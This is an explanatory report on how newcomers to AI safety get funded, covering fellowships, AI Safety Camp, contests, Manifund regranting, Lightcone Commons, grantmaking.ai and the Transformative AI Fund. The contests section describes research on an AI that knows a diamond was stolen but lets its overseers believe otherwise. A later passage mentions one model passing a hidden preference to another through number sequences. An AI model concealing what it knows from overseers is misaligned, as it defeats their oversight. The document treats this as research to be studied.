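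Programmes could make better use of what they learn about the applicants they reject. They could tell applicants who met the standard but missed out for lack of space, which would give them something to put in their next application. Organisations could also let near misses skip the first stage of another programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers two template rejection letters and argues that every organisation should at least point the people it rejects towards other opportunities. This would take little effort compared with the hours the applicants have already spent.

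### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp takes people the selective programmes miss. It runs part-time and online, so participants can keep a job and need no visa. Anyone can propose a project and apply to lead it, even if they are not an established researcher, and other participants join as team members. Organisers check that the plan is reasonable and unlikely to do harm, and that the lead can explain how it might reduce the risk from AI. Leading a project is much easier than mentoring, because it takes less experience to direct one project than to guide someone's development as a researcher.

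This makes the camp very cheap. In early 2025 it asked donors for $70,000 to run 35 projects, on top of about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. At its usual team size, that comes to roughly $700 per participant, compared with $19,200 for the MATS stipend alone. With $300,000, it could also have paid stipends of $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member. With $15,000, it would have cancelled the full programme and supported ten projects. The organisers planned to pay themselves about $30,500 each and wrote that they could not continue without private donors.

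An earlier appeal for money had started an argument about the quality of the camp's research. One critic took its publication record as a sign that the camp had declined, and an organiser agreed that its participants were less able on average than those at MATS. Some critics also objected that another organiser was promoting arguments that controlling AI is impossible, which a prominent alignment researcher had compared to crankery. One commenter put the chance that funders had a good reason for refusing the camp at more than 30%. Unknown applicants, whom the camp exists to help, face the same difficulty when people treat other funders' refusals as evidence against them.

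Defenders replied that papers were the wrong measure for a part-time introduction. One added that the camp's list had only eight papers since the first camp in 2018, so the rate didn't seem to have dropped much. The organisers counted about 50 pieces of research, including forum posts. A donor who worked at Apollo Research thought that four of the six people on his team had been through a camp, and he doubted he would have entered the field without it. The camp lists $1.4 million in later grants to its projects, although about two-thirds of the money went to two projects. Six projects received $179,000 in total from the Long-Term Future Fund.

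Some people whom nobody had vetted went on to do well after the camp, which counts in favour of a low bar when a place costs $700. The successes don't show how many did, and the camp, like MATS, has difficulty proving that they needed it. The criticism matters more when participants later seek funding, because a reference from an unknown project lead carries little weight with a grantmaker and admission to a programme with a low bar is weak evidence of ability. Participants therefore depend on the project itself being good.

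### Contests

With a contest, funders don't have to select people at all. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, offered prizes for proposals on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report information that it has and its supervisors can't see. For example, a system guarding a diamond may have information that a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture, while the people watching the camera think all is well. Contestants had to propose a way to train the system to report the information it has instead of what the people would believe. The judges then looked for a counterexample, a situation in which the training would still reward the wrong answer.

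The center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 28% of proposals won money. Winners needed no reference or degree, and they could now show work that experts had examined and paid for.

The method suited this problem because an expert could often find the flaw in a proposal without running an experiment, which is true of few research questions. A contest can give a beginner a track record, but it doesn't fund the months needed to build one. It pays only after the work is done, so it favours people with savings or free evenings, and nobody was paid for the time spent on the 141 proposals that won nothing.

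Selective programmes have since built smaller tests of this sort into their applications. In summer 2026, 394 MATS applicants took an exercise in research taste, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Graders marked the answers and had a category for applicants who had misused AI tools. Such misuse would be a bigger problem in an open contest now. A small team can read 197 proposals, but a language model can write a plausible one in minutes. Judges would need some other way to decide which entries to consider, and the obvious shortcut is to look at who sent them.

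### Whether the field still needs junior researchers

All of these programmes mainly produce beginners, but employers increasingly want researchers who can work independently. Hiring managers at AI safety organisations describe a shortage of experienced researchers who could supervise juniors, so they hire only juniors who can contribute with little supervision. Recent progress in AI seems to be strengthening this preference, because the tasks new researchers usually start with, such as coding an experiment someone else has designed, are among the easiest to hand to an AI system.

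Experience in other fields doesn't easily make up for the lack of a track record in AI safety. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals, most with long careers in other fields, described their attempts to move into AI safety. Several had spent hundreds of hours on applications and courses. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about events attended, programmes completed and familiarity with the field's vocabulary. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. The professionals volunteered for the interviews, so those with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented, but their accounts suggest that selectors judge seniority by experience within the field, so a manager with 20 years' experience elsewhere may look to them much like a graduate with no track record.

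The argument for continuing to train beginners is that they are the only likely source of future supervisors. Some fellows also do good research straight away. Fellows at Anthropic, for example, studied how one model can pass a preference for owls to another through sequences of numbers that don't mention owls. Training future supervisors matters less if AI systems take over most research within a few years, because many beginners will not become supervisors in time to help. If progress is slower, a field that stops training beginners will be short of experienced people for much longer. Funders could hedge by paying experienced researchers to become mentors, which would also make every junior place more valuable.

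AI tools also make a finished project weaker evidence of the applicant's ability. A beginner working alone can now produce checkable work in weeks that might once have taken months, but a grantmaker who reads it can no longer assume that the applicant wrote the code or worked out the argument. A mentor who met the applicant every week can say who did the thinking, so a mentor's reference is likely to become more valuable. People working alone will find it harder to get a reference like this.

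## Manifund: grants decided by people who know the field

In regranting, a funder gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who already know some of the researchers they might fund and make grants on their own judgement. Manifund has done this in AI safety every year since 2023. The model came from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme that ended when FTX collapsed. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just come from that fund, suggested copying the model and introduced Manifund to a donor. The first round started with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor.

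### From the donor to the researcher

A donor gives to the whole pool or to a particular regrantor, and adds 5% for Manifund's costs. In 2025 each regrantor's budget was generally $100,000 or more. The regrantor looks for people to fund, or notices a proposal posted on Manifund's website. A regrantor who decides to fund a project doesn't have to persuade a committee. They offer an amount and usually explain why on the project's public page. Manifund, a registered American charity, then approves the grant, handles the legal work and pays the researcher.

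Manifund says it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant. This is its speed for urgent grants, not an average, and it excludes the time the regrantor takes to find the applicant and decide. It therefore isn't comparable with the Long-Term Future Fund's median of 29 days from application to decision.

Manifund looks for regrantors who are good judges of people and projects, have contacts that other funders lack, and can spend time on the work, ideally at least five hours a month. Most have another job in the field, and Manifund mostly avoids inviting professional grantmakers.

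In the 2025 programme, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, with a median of $6,000 to $7,000. If each of the 13 spent five hours a month, that comes to less than seven hours per grant, including writing it up.

### How much goes to newcomers

Manifund doesn't report how much money goes to individuals who have never had a grant, so the table is a rough estimate based on the titles and amounts in Manifund's list.

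| Apparent use of the money, April 2025 to June 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The eight largest projects | $1.11M | 56% |
| One person's living costs, career change or travel | $0.12M | 6% |
| Other research that looks like the work of one person or a few | $0.27M | 14% |
| Everything else, such as events, videos and small organisations | $0.48M | 24% |

Individuals and very small teams therefore got perhaps $390,000, or about a fifth. The share for people without an earlier grant must be smaller, since one of these projects is described as a second phase and another came out of MATS. Some grants look like a newcomer's first. In September 2025, for example, Joel Becker, then at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave $32,000 for someone's three-month career transition. But BlueDot has given $5.3 million in career transition grants, so Manifund's regrantors are a minor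 source of money for beginners.

The largest recipient was Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It got $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 after asking Forethought to apply. Regrantors can support organisations like this, but doing so leaves much less than the programme's total for people whom no other funder has noticed.

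### Five weeks of Rob Long's time

In 2023 the philosopher Rob Long wanted to run experiments on whether AI systems might be conscious. He thought of asking an AI company for a desk and access to its models, but wasn't sure he should. Becker had been nudging him towards this work since they talked earlier that year, and found it ["preposterous"](https://manifund.org) that one of the world's top experts would hesitate to make such a small request.

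In October he paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Long wrote in his proposal that he would otherwise have spent those weeks on articles, interviews, and applications for jobs and funding.

Long finished a paper with Ethan Perez on whether a model's statements about itself can help show if it deserves moral consideration. In a later update on his Manifund profile page, he called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

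An ordinary application would have suited Long badly, because a wait of 29 days is nearly as long as the five weeks he needed. He already had a track record that any funder could have checked. The Center for AI Safety's *Robert Long* mentions a doctorate from New York University and a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he had just released a report on AI consciousness. Becker also knew personally that Long was hesitating and that a small sum would let him start.

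### The first money for Timaeus

The grant that Manifund is proudest of went to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues in August 2023. They wanted six months to test whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. The core team of four included a professor, and the group had already run a conference on the subject.

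Richardson, a Manifund employee, writes in the 2025 review *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the main funder was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,200. Two of them joined because of Hubinger's endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. The group became an organisation called Timaeus. Hoogland said the money let them start months earlier, and he was fairly sure the public endorsements helped them raise more.

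Even this grant involved some waiting. Manifund's Austin Chen remembers a "game of chicken" in which every regrantor thought Timaeus was obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay for it. A reader of Manifund's later post about Timaeus suggested that large funders repay small ones who gave first. If a small funder gives $50,000 and a large one later gives $500,000, the large funder's grant would include $50,000 to repay the small one. Small funders would then have a reason to back projects they expect others to support.

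### Whether the stake grew 53 times

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the Timaeus grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and its donors had bought shares:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. In June 2026 it announced a merger into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of this, or $32 million.
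3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

The third step assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. A company that sells a tenth of itself for $599,700 is worth about $6 million. If it later sells a tenth for $32 million, it is worth $320 million, or 53 times as much.

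But the calculation omits dilution. When a company issues new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold a 20% stake each time, the 2023 investors would have kept about 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. The stake would exceed the budget only if Timaeus had sold less than about 12% in each round.

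The 20% credit is also a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus. At 50%, the stake would be worth about $19 million before dilution, but below 14% it would be worth less than the budget.

A deeper problem is that the calculation treats a later grant as a measure of value. The $160 million is money for Resolution to spend, and its size reflects the results Coefficient Giving hopes for. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* described Resolution as very new, so it has had little time to produce results. If the grant is a mistake, Manifund's method still counts it as a return.

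Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without Manifund, though perhaps after a delay of several months. If the grant raised Timaeus's chance of reaching this point from 80% to 90%, Manifund could claim a tenth of the $32 million, or $3.2 million. That is still 22 times what the regrantors paid, so the grant looks very good on Manifund's own measure, though $3.2 million no longer covers the cost of the whole programme.

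### What a few successes can prove

Manifund responds to doubts about the rest of its grants by arguing that giving is "hits-based", so a few large successes can prove the programme's worth. This is correct in principle. If one grant really did enough good to justify the entire budget, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant achieved nothing.

Timaeus's success is much weaker evidence that regrantors choose well. They have backed 201 projects. If each project has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding on that scale, the chance of at least one such success is 63%. If regrantors are half as good, with a 1 in 400 chance per project, it is still 40%. One big success therefore does little to distinguish good regrantors from mediocre ones, so a donor choosing between Manifund and another funder needs to know how the ordinary grants turned out.

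Manifund does not publish a failure rate. Its examples come from a fundraising appeal, for which it had an AI model rank past grants and then picked six of the top eight. Richardson's review is more candid, and describes three grants that were poor fits for regranting: $200,000 for a confidential project at Epoch AI, a research organisation; $100,000 for SaferAI, a French policy group that was growing fast; and $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Hendrycks objected that the Center for AI Safety project had launched only weeks earlier and was too new to judge.

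These three grants add up to about 11% of all the money regrantors have given. The complaint was that established organisations could have raised the money elsewhere. Richardson did not call the grants failures, and Chen said some of the recipients deserved far more money. The review therefore can't show donors interested in beginners how often a small grant to an unknown person produces nothing.

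### The objection about personal networks

Critics of regranting worry that it favours people who already know a regrantor. Manifund encourages regrantors to make "local" grants, within their own networks, and prefers Hubinger to fund people he mentored at MATS rather than MATS itself. Such grants make good use of what he knows about those people, but they don't help someone who never got into MATS.

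The regrantors' published reasons show how much they rely on other people's opinions. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a team after several people he trusted recommended it. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

Before Manifund existed, Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021) that it was hard to get funding without personal recommendations. He wanted a centre in the European Union, partly to assess people outside British and American social circles. But he also thought a first research grant was easy to get and long-term support was harder. These views could both be true if a first grant is easy to get mainly for people with a recommendation.

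JJ Hepburn, who ran the support organisation AI Safety Support, said in the same interviews that some people are capable but "unassessably so". When he talked to applicants for a job he had advertised, including some he had rejected, he learned things their applications had left out. For example, an applicant might mention belonging to a group without saying that they had founded it. A conversation can bring out this missing information, but someone first has to decide that the applicant is worth talking to.

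The interviewer warned that these people were not a random sample, and none of the interviews measures how many good researchers go unfunded because they lack contacts. Hubinger's interview does show how a newcomer can make one. He was mentoring 14 people from an introductory course for half an hour a week each, and then kept half of them for an hour a week, so a regrantor who teaches can get to know strangers within a few months.

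### Whether many regrantors see more than one committee

Manifund replies that every grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so people with different contacts will find opportunities that others miss. It also expects many people's first $100,000 of grants to do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person can start with the best opportunities they know about.

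This helps more if the regrantors know different people. Suppose 2,000 people could do useful research, and each of 13 regrantors knows 150 of them. If their contacts are independent, the regrantors together know about 64% of the 2,000. If all their contacts come from the same circle of 500, the regrantors know almost everyone in that circle, which is 25% of the total. A committee of three with independent contacts would know 21%, so having ten more people adds very little if they all draw on one circle.

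The grant list suggests a good deal of overlap. Seven of the eight largest projects had more than one regrantor. Ryan Kidd of MATS made 38 of the 146 grants. He and two other Manifund regrantors were also the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a separate $1 million round that pays through Manifund. But the smaller grants reached well beyond the usual cities and included travel money for a researcher in China, support for New Zealand's first AI safety conference and $5,000 for a group in Germany. Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's first website, agreed that geographic diversity seemed important for getting the most out of regranting.

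The 2026 plan would add regrantors. With $2 million, Manifund could again give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 more people $50,000 each. A follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, names people Manifund would like to give $50,000 each if it raises $2 million, enough for 40 of them. Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to put their own money into their regranting budgets. Leo Gao has already tried this, with ten $10,000 grants for unusual ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

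Applicants can also reach a regrantor without an introduction by posting a proposal. Neuronpedia, whose tools for studying the inside of AI models are now used at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, got its first $2,500 this way. Manifund also plans to pay attention to referrals from scouts and build a database of everyone in AI safety, which language models would search for people who should apply. This could help regrantors find people they don't know, but they would still have to judge whether those people were any good, and five hours a month leaves little time for that.

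## The funding platforms that opened in 2026

Three new sources of small AI safety grants opened in the summer of 2026: Lightcone Commons, grantmaking.ai and the Transformative AI Fund. The people behind them expected far more money to reach the field soon, much of it from AI company staff who had never run a grant programme. These donors would need help finding projects and judging applicants, and the field already had too few people who could do that work. All three sources accept applications from individuals, but their terms suit some beginners much better than others.

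### How much new money to expect

EA Funds relied on a forecast from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money, using the companies' May 2026 valuations.

| Pool | How Ransohoff calculated it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, at a value of $850 billion | $220 billion |
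| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in Anthropic, at a value of $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because the company's value had grown | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion. If the owners spend 10% of it each year, all causes together would receive $37 billion a year, compared with the roughly $600 billion Americans now give. Ransohoff's upper estimate assumes that both companies double in value and the donors spend 15% a year. That comes to $111 billion a year, which the essay gives as roughly $100 billion.

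The spending rate is the weakest assumption. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already set aside for charity, pay out 20–25%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one person thinks the estimate is probably about right, while another thinks it could be far too high or far too low. In two earlier periods when great fortunes formed, the wealthy gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Those rates apply to private wealth, while Ransohoff's applies to money that donors have already pledged or put into a charity. But a pledge without a deadline can stay unspent for decades, and at 1% the $370 billion would produce only $3.7 billion a year. The Next Web also gives a figure of $40 billion for the coming wave, but it is not a second estimate because it comes from Ransohoff's essay.

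Beginners may also be unable to get most of the money. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of the total and takes no general applications. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of its assets, though it can also give to other causes.

Suppose a tenth of the new money goes to AI safety, and funders that specialise in small grants get 1.2% of that, the same as their expected share of the field's giving in 2026. If the new money comes to $37 billion a year, they would have another $44 million, enough for about 700 grants the size of BlueDot's average career transition grant. If it comes to $3.7 billion, they could make about 70. Even 70 more grants would be welcome to beginners, but funders that hire enough staff for 700 may have to let people go if there is only money for 70.

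### How the S-Process splits a bill

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, built Lightcone Commons for donors who want help choosing grants but don't want to hand over control. The platform is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money, and can leave if they dislike what they see. They pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, made up of 2% for the evaluators whose advice they follow and 3% for the platform.

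The method is called the S-Process, where the S stands for "simulation", because the software lets funders see what would happen if they trusted different evaluators (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator estimates how valuable every further dollar would be to each project. The first $40,000 for a researcher might be worth a great deal, and the next $40,000 much less. The software uses these estimates to work out the order in which the evaluator would spend any given budget. Funders then do the same for evaluators, choosing whose advice to follow first and when to switch to another's. Funders can also rank projects directly.

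When several people want to pay for the same project, the software divides the cost. Suppose funder A has $600,000 to give, funder B has $400,000, and a project needs $150,000. A would pay for the first $100,000 but would then rather fund other projects, while B would pay for all of it.

1. A and B share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so A pays $60,000 and B pays $40,000.
2. B pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings B's cost to $90,000.
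3. A has saved $40,000 compared with paying the first $100,000 alone, and B has saved $60,000 compared with paying for everything.
4. Each spends the savings on the next project on its list, where the software may find another overlap and repeat the calculation.

The rule stops funders from waiting in the hope that someone else will pay, as Manifund's regrantors did with Timaeus. It can also help an unknown applicant whom only one evaluator has noticed. Suppose an evaluator with $500,000 to direct ranks three popular organisations, which need $600,000 in total, above an unknown researcher who needs $40,000. Alone, the evaluator would run out of money before reaching the researcher. If others pay half the cost of the three organisations, the evaluator spends $300,000 on them and can fund the researcher in full. Nobody else has to agree, because funders and evaluators on the platform cannot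 block each other's grants.

The researcher still needs one evaluator to read the application and rank it high enough. Evaluators earn 2% of whatever they direct, so they receive $10,000 for directing $500,000 whether it goes to one organisation or to a dozen individuals, even though the dozen applications take far more reading.

### Speculation grants

A round of the S-Process at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, so the fund also gives chosen people, called speculators, budgets for fast grants. Speculators make these speculation grants alone, ahead of the full round. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

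Speculation grants also decide who gets into the round. In 2026 an applicant was guaranteed consideration only if a speculator gave them a grant no later than two weeks after the deadline. One of the fund's evaluators could add an application without a speculation grant, but this was rare. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, though this is a share of evaluated applications, not of everyone who applied.

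Even after this filter, evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider in the 2026 round. The fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. An evaluator who had taken part in four rounds, and usually spent much longer than 30 hours, wrote that nobody could keep track of so many applications and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Charitable applicants also needed charity status or a host that had it. A beginner therefore needed a speculator, and usually a host, before an evaluator would consider the application.

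Lightcone Infrastructure had already tried a version that was easier for individuals to use, called Lightspeed Grants, which it ran in 2023 with $5 million, mostly from Tallinn. Individuals could ask for as little as $5,000 on a form meant to take an hour or two, and Lightspeed arranged a fiscal sponsor when they needed one. The organisers held weekly sessions where nervous applicants could fill in the form with other people. Applicants in a hurry could request a decision within 14 days from people with speculation budgets.

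Lightspeed chose its evaluators partly for their networks, which it expected to include applicants and their referees. It also listed seven past grants by other funds as examples of what it wanted to support. None paid for a newcomer's own research, though one went to MATS. Individuals could apply, but the organisers were not necessarily looking for unknown people.

### What Lightcone Commons changes for unknown applicants

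Lightcone Commons applicants no longer need a speculation grant to be considered on the same basis as everyone else. Individuals can apply without a legal entity, and the platform acts as fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the form has four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details. Applicants can keep editing after they submit, for example to add the result of a newly finished experiment. The platform probably cannot pay people in Russia or India.

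No application is guaranteed a full evaluation, however. A screening team reads and labels each one when it arrives, but evaluators may ignore anything outside the subjects they know. This is a sensible response to the overload at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because nine minutes from someone who knows nothing about a subject is worth little. It is riskier for applicants whose work fits no evaluator's field. They no longer face a formal barrier, but they may fail because no evaluator looked at their application.

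Shared evaluations could correct one mistake described earlier, that of treating every refusal by another funder as evidence against the applicant. If evaluators record their reasons, other funders can see whether someone found a problem or nobody had time to review the application. Sharing also has a drawback for beginners. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can see an application and may pass it to outside referees. Evaluators in later rounds will also be able to read many of the comments from earlier rounds, so a clumsy first application could harm a second one a year later.

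The waits are long for someone living on savings. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, planned a round every three months, with applications due two months before each decision. An applicant who met the first deadline, on 22 August, was due an answer by about 22 October. Someone who applied a day late would wait five months, until around 22 January. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is three and a half months, compared with a median of 29 days at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and early 2023. Habryka told applicants to expect their money within another month, although funders have two months to pay.

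To shorten the wait for money, funders can give budgets to "direct grantors", who work much like speculators. If a grantor gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the same project $40,000, the first $10,000 of the award repays the grantor and the researcher gets the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. Grantors who want to keep their budgets therefore have a reason to pick projects that other evaluators will also like, which is bad for unknown researchers. Habryka's remedy is to encourage funders to partly repay grantors for projects that narrowly miss an award, and to give more money to grantors whose grants turn out well. He expected few direct grants in the first round, but eventually wants most successful applicants to get some money within one or two weeks.

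The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million. By 14 November Lightcone Commons had decided its grants and published a report on them. The total is a poor guide to how much beginners received, because organisations could easily absorb $20 million. It would be more useful to know how many individuals got money, and how many of them had never had a grant before. Until someone counts them, the evidence that Lightcone Commons helps unknown people is its rules.

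Those rules make it easier to apply, but it isn't clear that they reduce the evidence an applicant needs. Evaluators must still compare funding a beginner's six months of study with giving another $40,000 to an organisation they know, and they can choose not to read about the beginner.

### Public profiles on grantmaking.ai

The founders of grantmaking.ai want to solve a different problem: new donors can't find out who needs money or what experienced people think of them. Their website is meant to hold a public profile of every organisation, project and independent researcher in the field. The team fills in what it can from public sources, and the people described can take over their profiles and add their savings, fundraising goals and applications to other funders. Reviewers and other users endorse projects or comment on them, so a donor with $500,000 can quickly see which ones several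 trusted people like.

The team launched a $1 million round on 29 June 2026 to attract applicants. Matt Brooks, the site's lead developer, announced it in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), and the donor Anton Makiievskyi supplied the money. Grants could be between $5,000 and $50,000. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which left $900,000 for between 18 and 180 other grants.

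The organisers guaranteed a priority review to applicants who met the 13 July deadline, and aimed to make every decision by 28 July. A turnaround of about two weeks would match BlueDot's career transition grants and be far faster than a round on Lightcone Commons. But 28 July was a target, and applicants may have got their answers on a different date. The organisers also intended to publish their decisions, which would let outsiders compare the actual dates with the target and count how many newcomers won funding. If the first round went well, they hoped to give away about $1 million every month.

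The grants were a suitable size for individuals and didn't require a legal entity, but they did require a track record from the people least likely to have one. Manifund, which handled the payments, described career transitions and exploratory work as eligible when "justified by prior accomplishments". A software engineer with impressive past work could meet this condition before doing any AI safety research, but a recent graduate with only a plan probably could not.

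Endorsements may widen the gap further. Someone who has been through MATS can ask a mentor to comment, while an applicant without connections may get no comments at all. A donor cannot tell whether an application without comments is weak or simply unread. In the discussion of the launch, one commenter worried that the first few comments or familiar names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately before showing them the discussion. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for this round.

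The commenting budgets offer beginners another way into the field. Reviewing a proposal takes an evening, needs no grant, and leaves public evidence of how well the reviewer thinks. The organisers hope to find new grantmakers this way. This evidence could also help aspiring researchers, since finding flaws in other people's experiments is part of research, but it doesn't show that they can finish an experiment of their own.

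Small grants don't always solve the problem. In another exchange, a volunteer who did AI safety projects alongside a full-time job wrote that $5,000 would make little difference to them. They wanted to do the work full-time once they had more experience, but only if they knew they would have enough money. They asked whether several funders could each promise part of a salary, to be paid only if the rest was raised and the volunteer quit their job. One of the organisers replied that a good application would probably find one person willing to pay the whole amount, and advised setting the minimum at whatever it would take to quit, such as $30,000 for six months. He thought there was plenty of money and a shortage of "great applicants".

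That advice works for someone who can already write a great application. Conditional promises would be more useful to someone with a middling application, to whom three donors might each give $10,000 but none would give $30,000. The S-Process partly solves this by letting funders share a cost, but it does not guarantee that their shares will add up to the smallest sum the applicant can use.

### The Transformative AI Fund and the case for fast decisions

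The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, started with about $1 million and is trying to raise several times more. EA Funds says grants will typically be below $150,000 and expects few above $300,000. The initial $1 million would cover six or seven grants of $150,000, or about 23 at the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $43,000.

EA Funds argues that slow decisions lose good people. Someone who can't get an answer in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead, even if the project they gave up would have done more good. The argument is convincing for applicants who have a job offer that expires in two weeks or very little money left to live on, and a slow funder ends up choosing among people who can wait.

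For a beginner, though, the safer choice is not always a loss. A doctorate or an engineering job may provide supervision, an income and checkable work, which the next funder will ask for. EA Funds does not report how many applicants it has lost this way or what happened to them. The argument is stronger for someone starting an organisation than for someone who wants to learn a skill, because a partner or an opportunity may be gone a year later.

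The fund has not yet promised a response time. EA Funds said that answers would be slower at first while the team settled in, and that it would publish actual response times in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time and was hiring one associate to work mainly on grants. If applications reach the 90 a month that the Long-Term Future Fund received in early 2023, two people each working 160 hours a month would have about three and a half hours per application. That is enough for a careful reading and a call, but only if they spend no time on payments, reports or fundraising.

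Like Manifund, EA Funds expects a few large successes to make up for many grants that achieve little, so it is willing to lose money on unproven people. But it looks for those successes mainly among new organisations. It says the field already has many courses, fellowships and study grants to develop people, but much less support for starting organisations. It wants to reduce the risk for founders, and gives the example of a pilot that would not run without a first $25,000.

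A first-time founder could therefore do well here. The graduate in the earlier example, who wants $42,000 to study how language models represent facts, is eligible but is asking for the kind of support EA Funds thinks others already provide. The graduate's three months of savings could run out before a Lightcone Commons round reached a decision, and grantmaking.ai might ask for prior accomplishments. A BlueDot career transition grant looks like the better first application if the graduate can show some evidence of having already started.

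## Researchers' accounts of the time before a first grant

Some applicants have described how they lived before anyone paid them for research, and two of their careers are documented in some detail. The Long-Term Future Fund approved Joseph Bloom's $50,000 request partly because of a solid write-up. A programmer in southern Japan, who posts on LessWrong as rmoehn, gave up after four years.

| | Joseph Bloom | rmoehn |
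|---|---|---|
| Background | Degrees in computational biology and statistics, then two years at a start-up | Bachelor's degree in computer science, finished in 2014 |
| Start of the attempt | 2022 | April 2016 |
| First money | A regrant from the FTX programme in 2022, before he left his job | Support from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, from about January 2019 |
| Time from start to first money | A few months, while employed | Nearly three years |
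| Later applications | Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund donors and Lightspeed Grants | Refusals from two funds in early 2020 |
| Afterwards | Leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute | Took a software engineering job |

### Joseph Bloom

Manifund counts its July 2023 grant to Joseph Bloom among its best. It says he had been an independent researcher for six months, and that $25,000 from the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch let him continue for another six. Bloom already had other funding, so this was not a first grant after six months of unpaid work. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio* (2023), an interview with his brother, he says he left a start-up that studied proteins after receiving an FTX regrant meant to help him learn. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave him $50,000 before Manifund's grant.

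Bloom, who had trained in biology, spent his first two or three months deciding what to work on. He took courses in biosecurity and AI, questioned experts and wrote out how a pathogen might cause human extinction. He concluded that AI was the larger risk and that he could help in more ways than he had assumed. At the time, he had no research plan to show a funder, and he described himself online as being on a regrant "to find ways to help with Biosecurity/AI".

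Manifund also passed on $25,000 from a second donor, Dylan Mavrides, and Bloom's Manifund account shows that he withdrew $51,400 in all. With the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, Bloom received at least $101,400, so the $25,000 from Abramovitch that Manifund highlights was no more than a quarter of his early funding.

Bloom's work went slowly at first. He was studying small models that act in simple grid-shaped worlds, and several standard techniques failed on them. He published two posts that attracted little attention, and in a progress report on Manifund he wrote that he could not claim to have moved the field forward much. Other researchers suggested that the slow pace might mean he should change direction. He switched, with his two main donors' agreement, to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into concepts people can often recognise. He wrote his own software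 for training them, and by then Neel Nanda was supervising him through MATS.

This second project produced SAE Lens, a software library that many other interpretability researchers now use. It also led to a collaboration on a set of tools called Gemma Scope with Google DeepMind, which had turned him down for a job in 2023. A donor who had judged him after four months on his original project might reasonably have stopped funding him.

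### rmoehn

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) begins with rmoehn's year as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he ran experiments on interrupting AI systems while they learn and spent much of his time looking for a job or internship. From 2017 he lived on part-time work. He started writing a program he hoped would get him hired by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit. Ought did not hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

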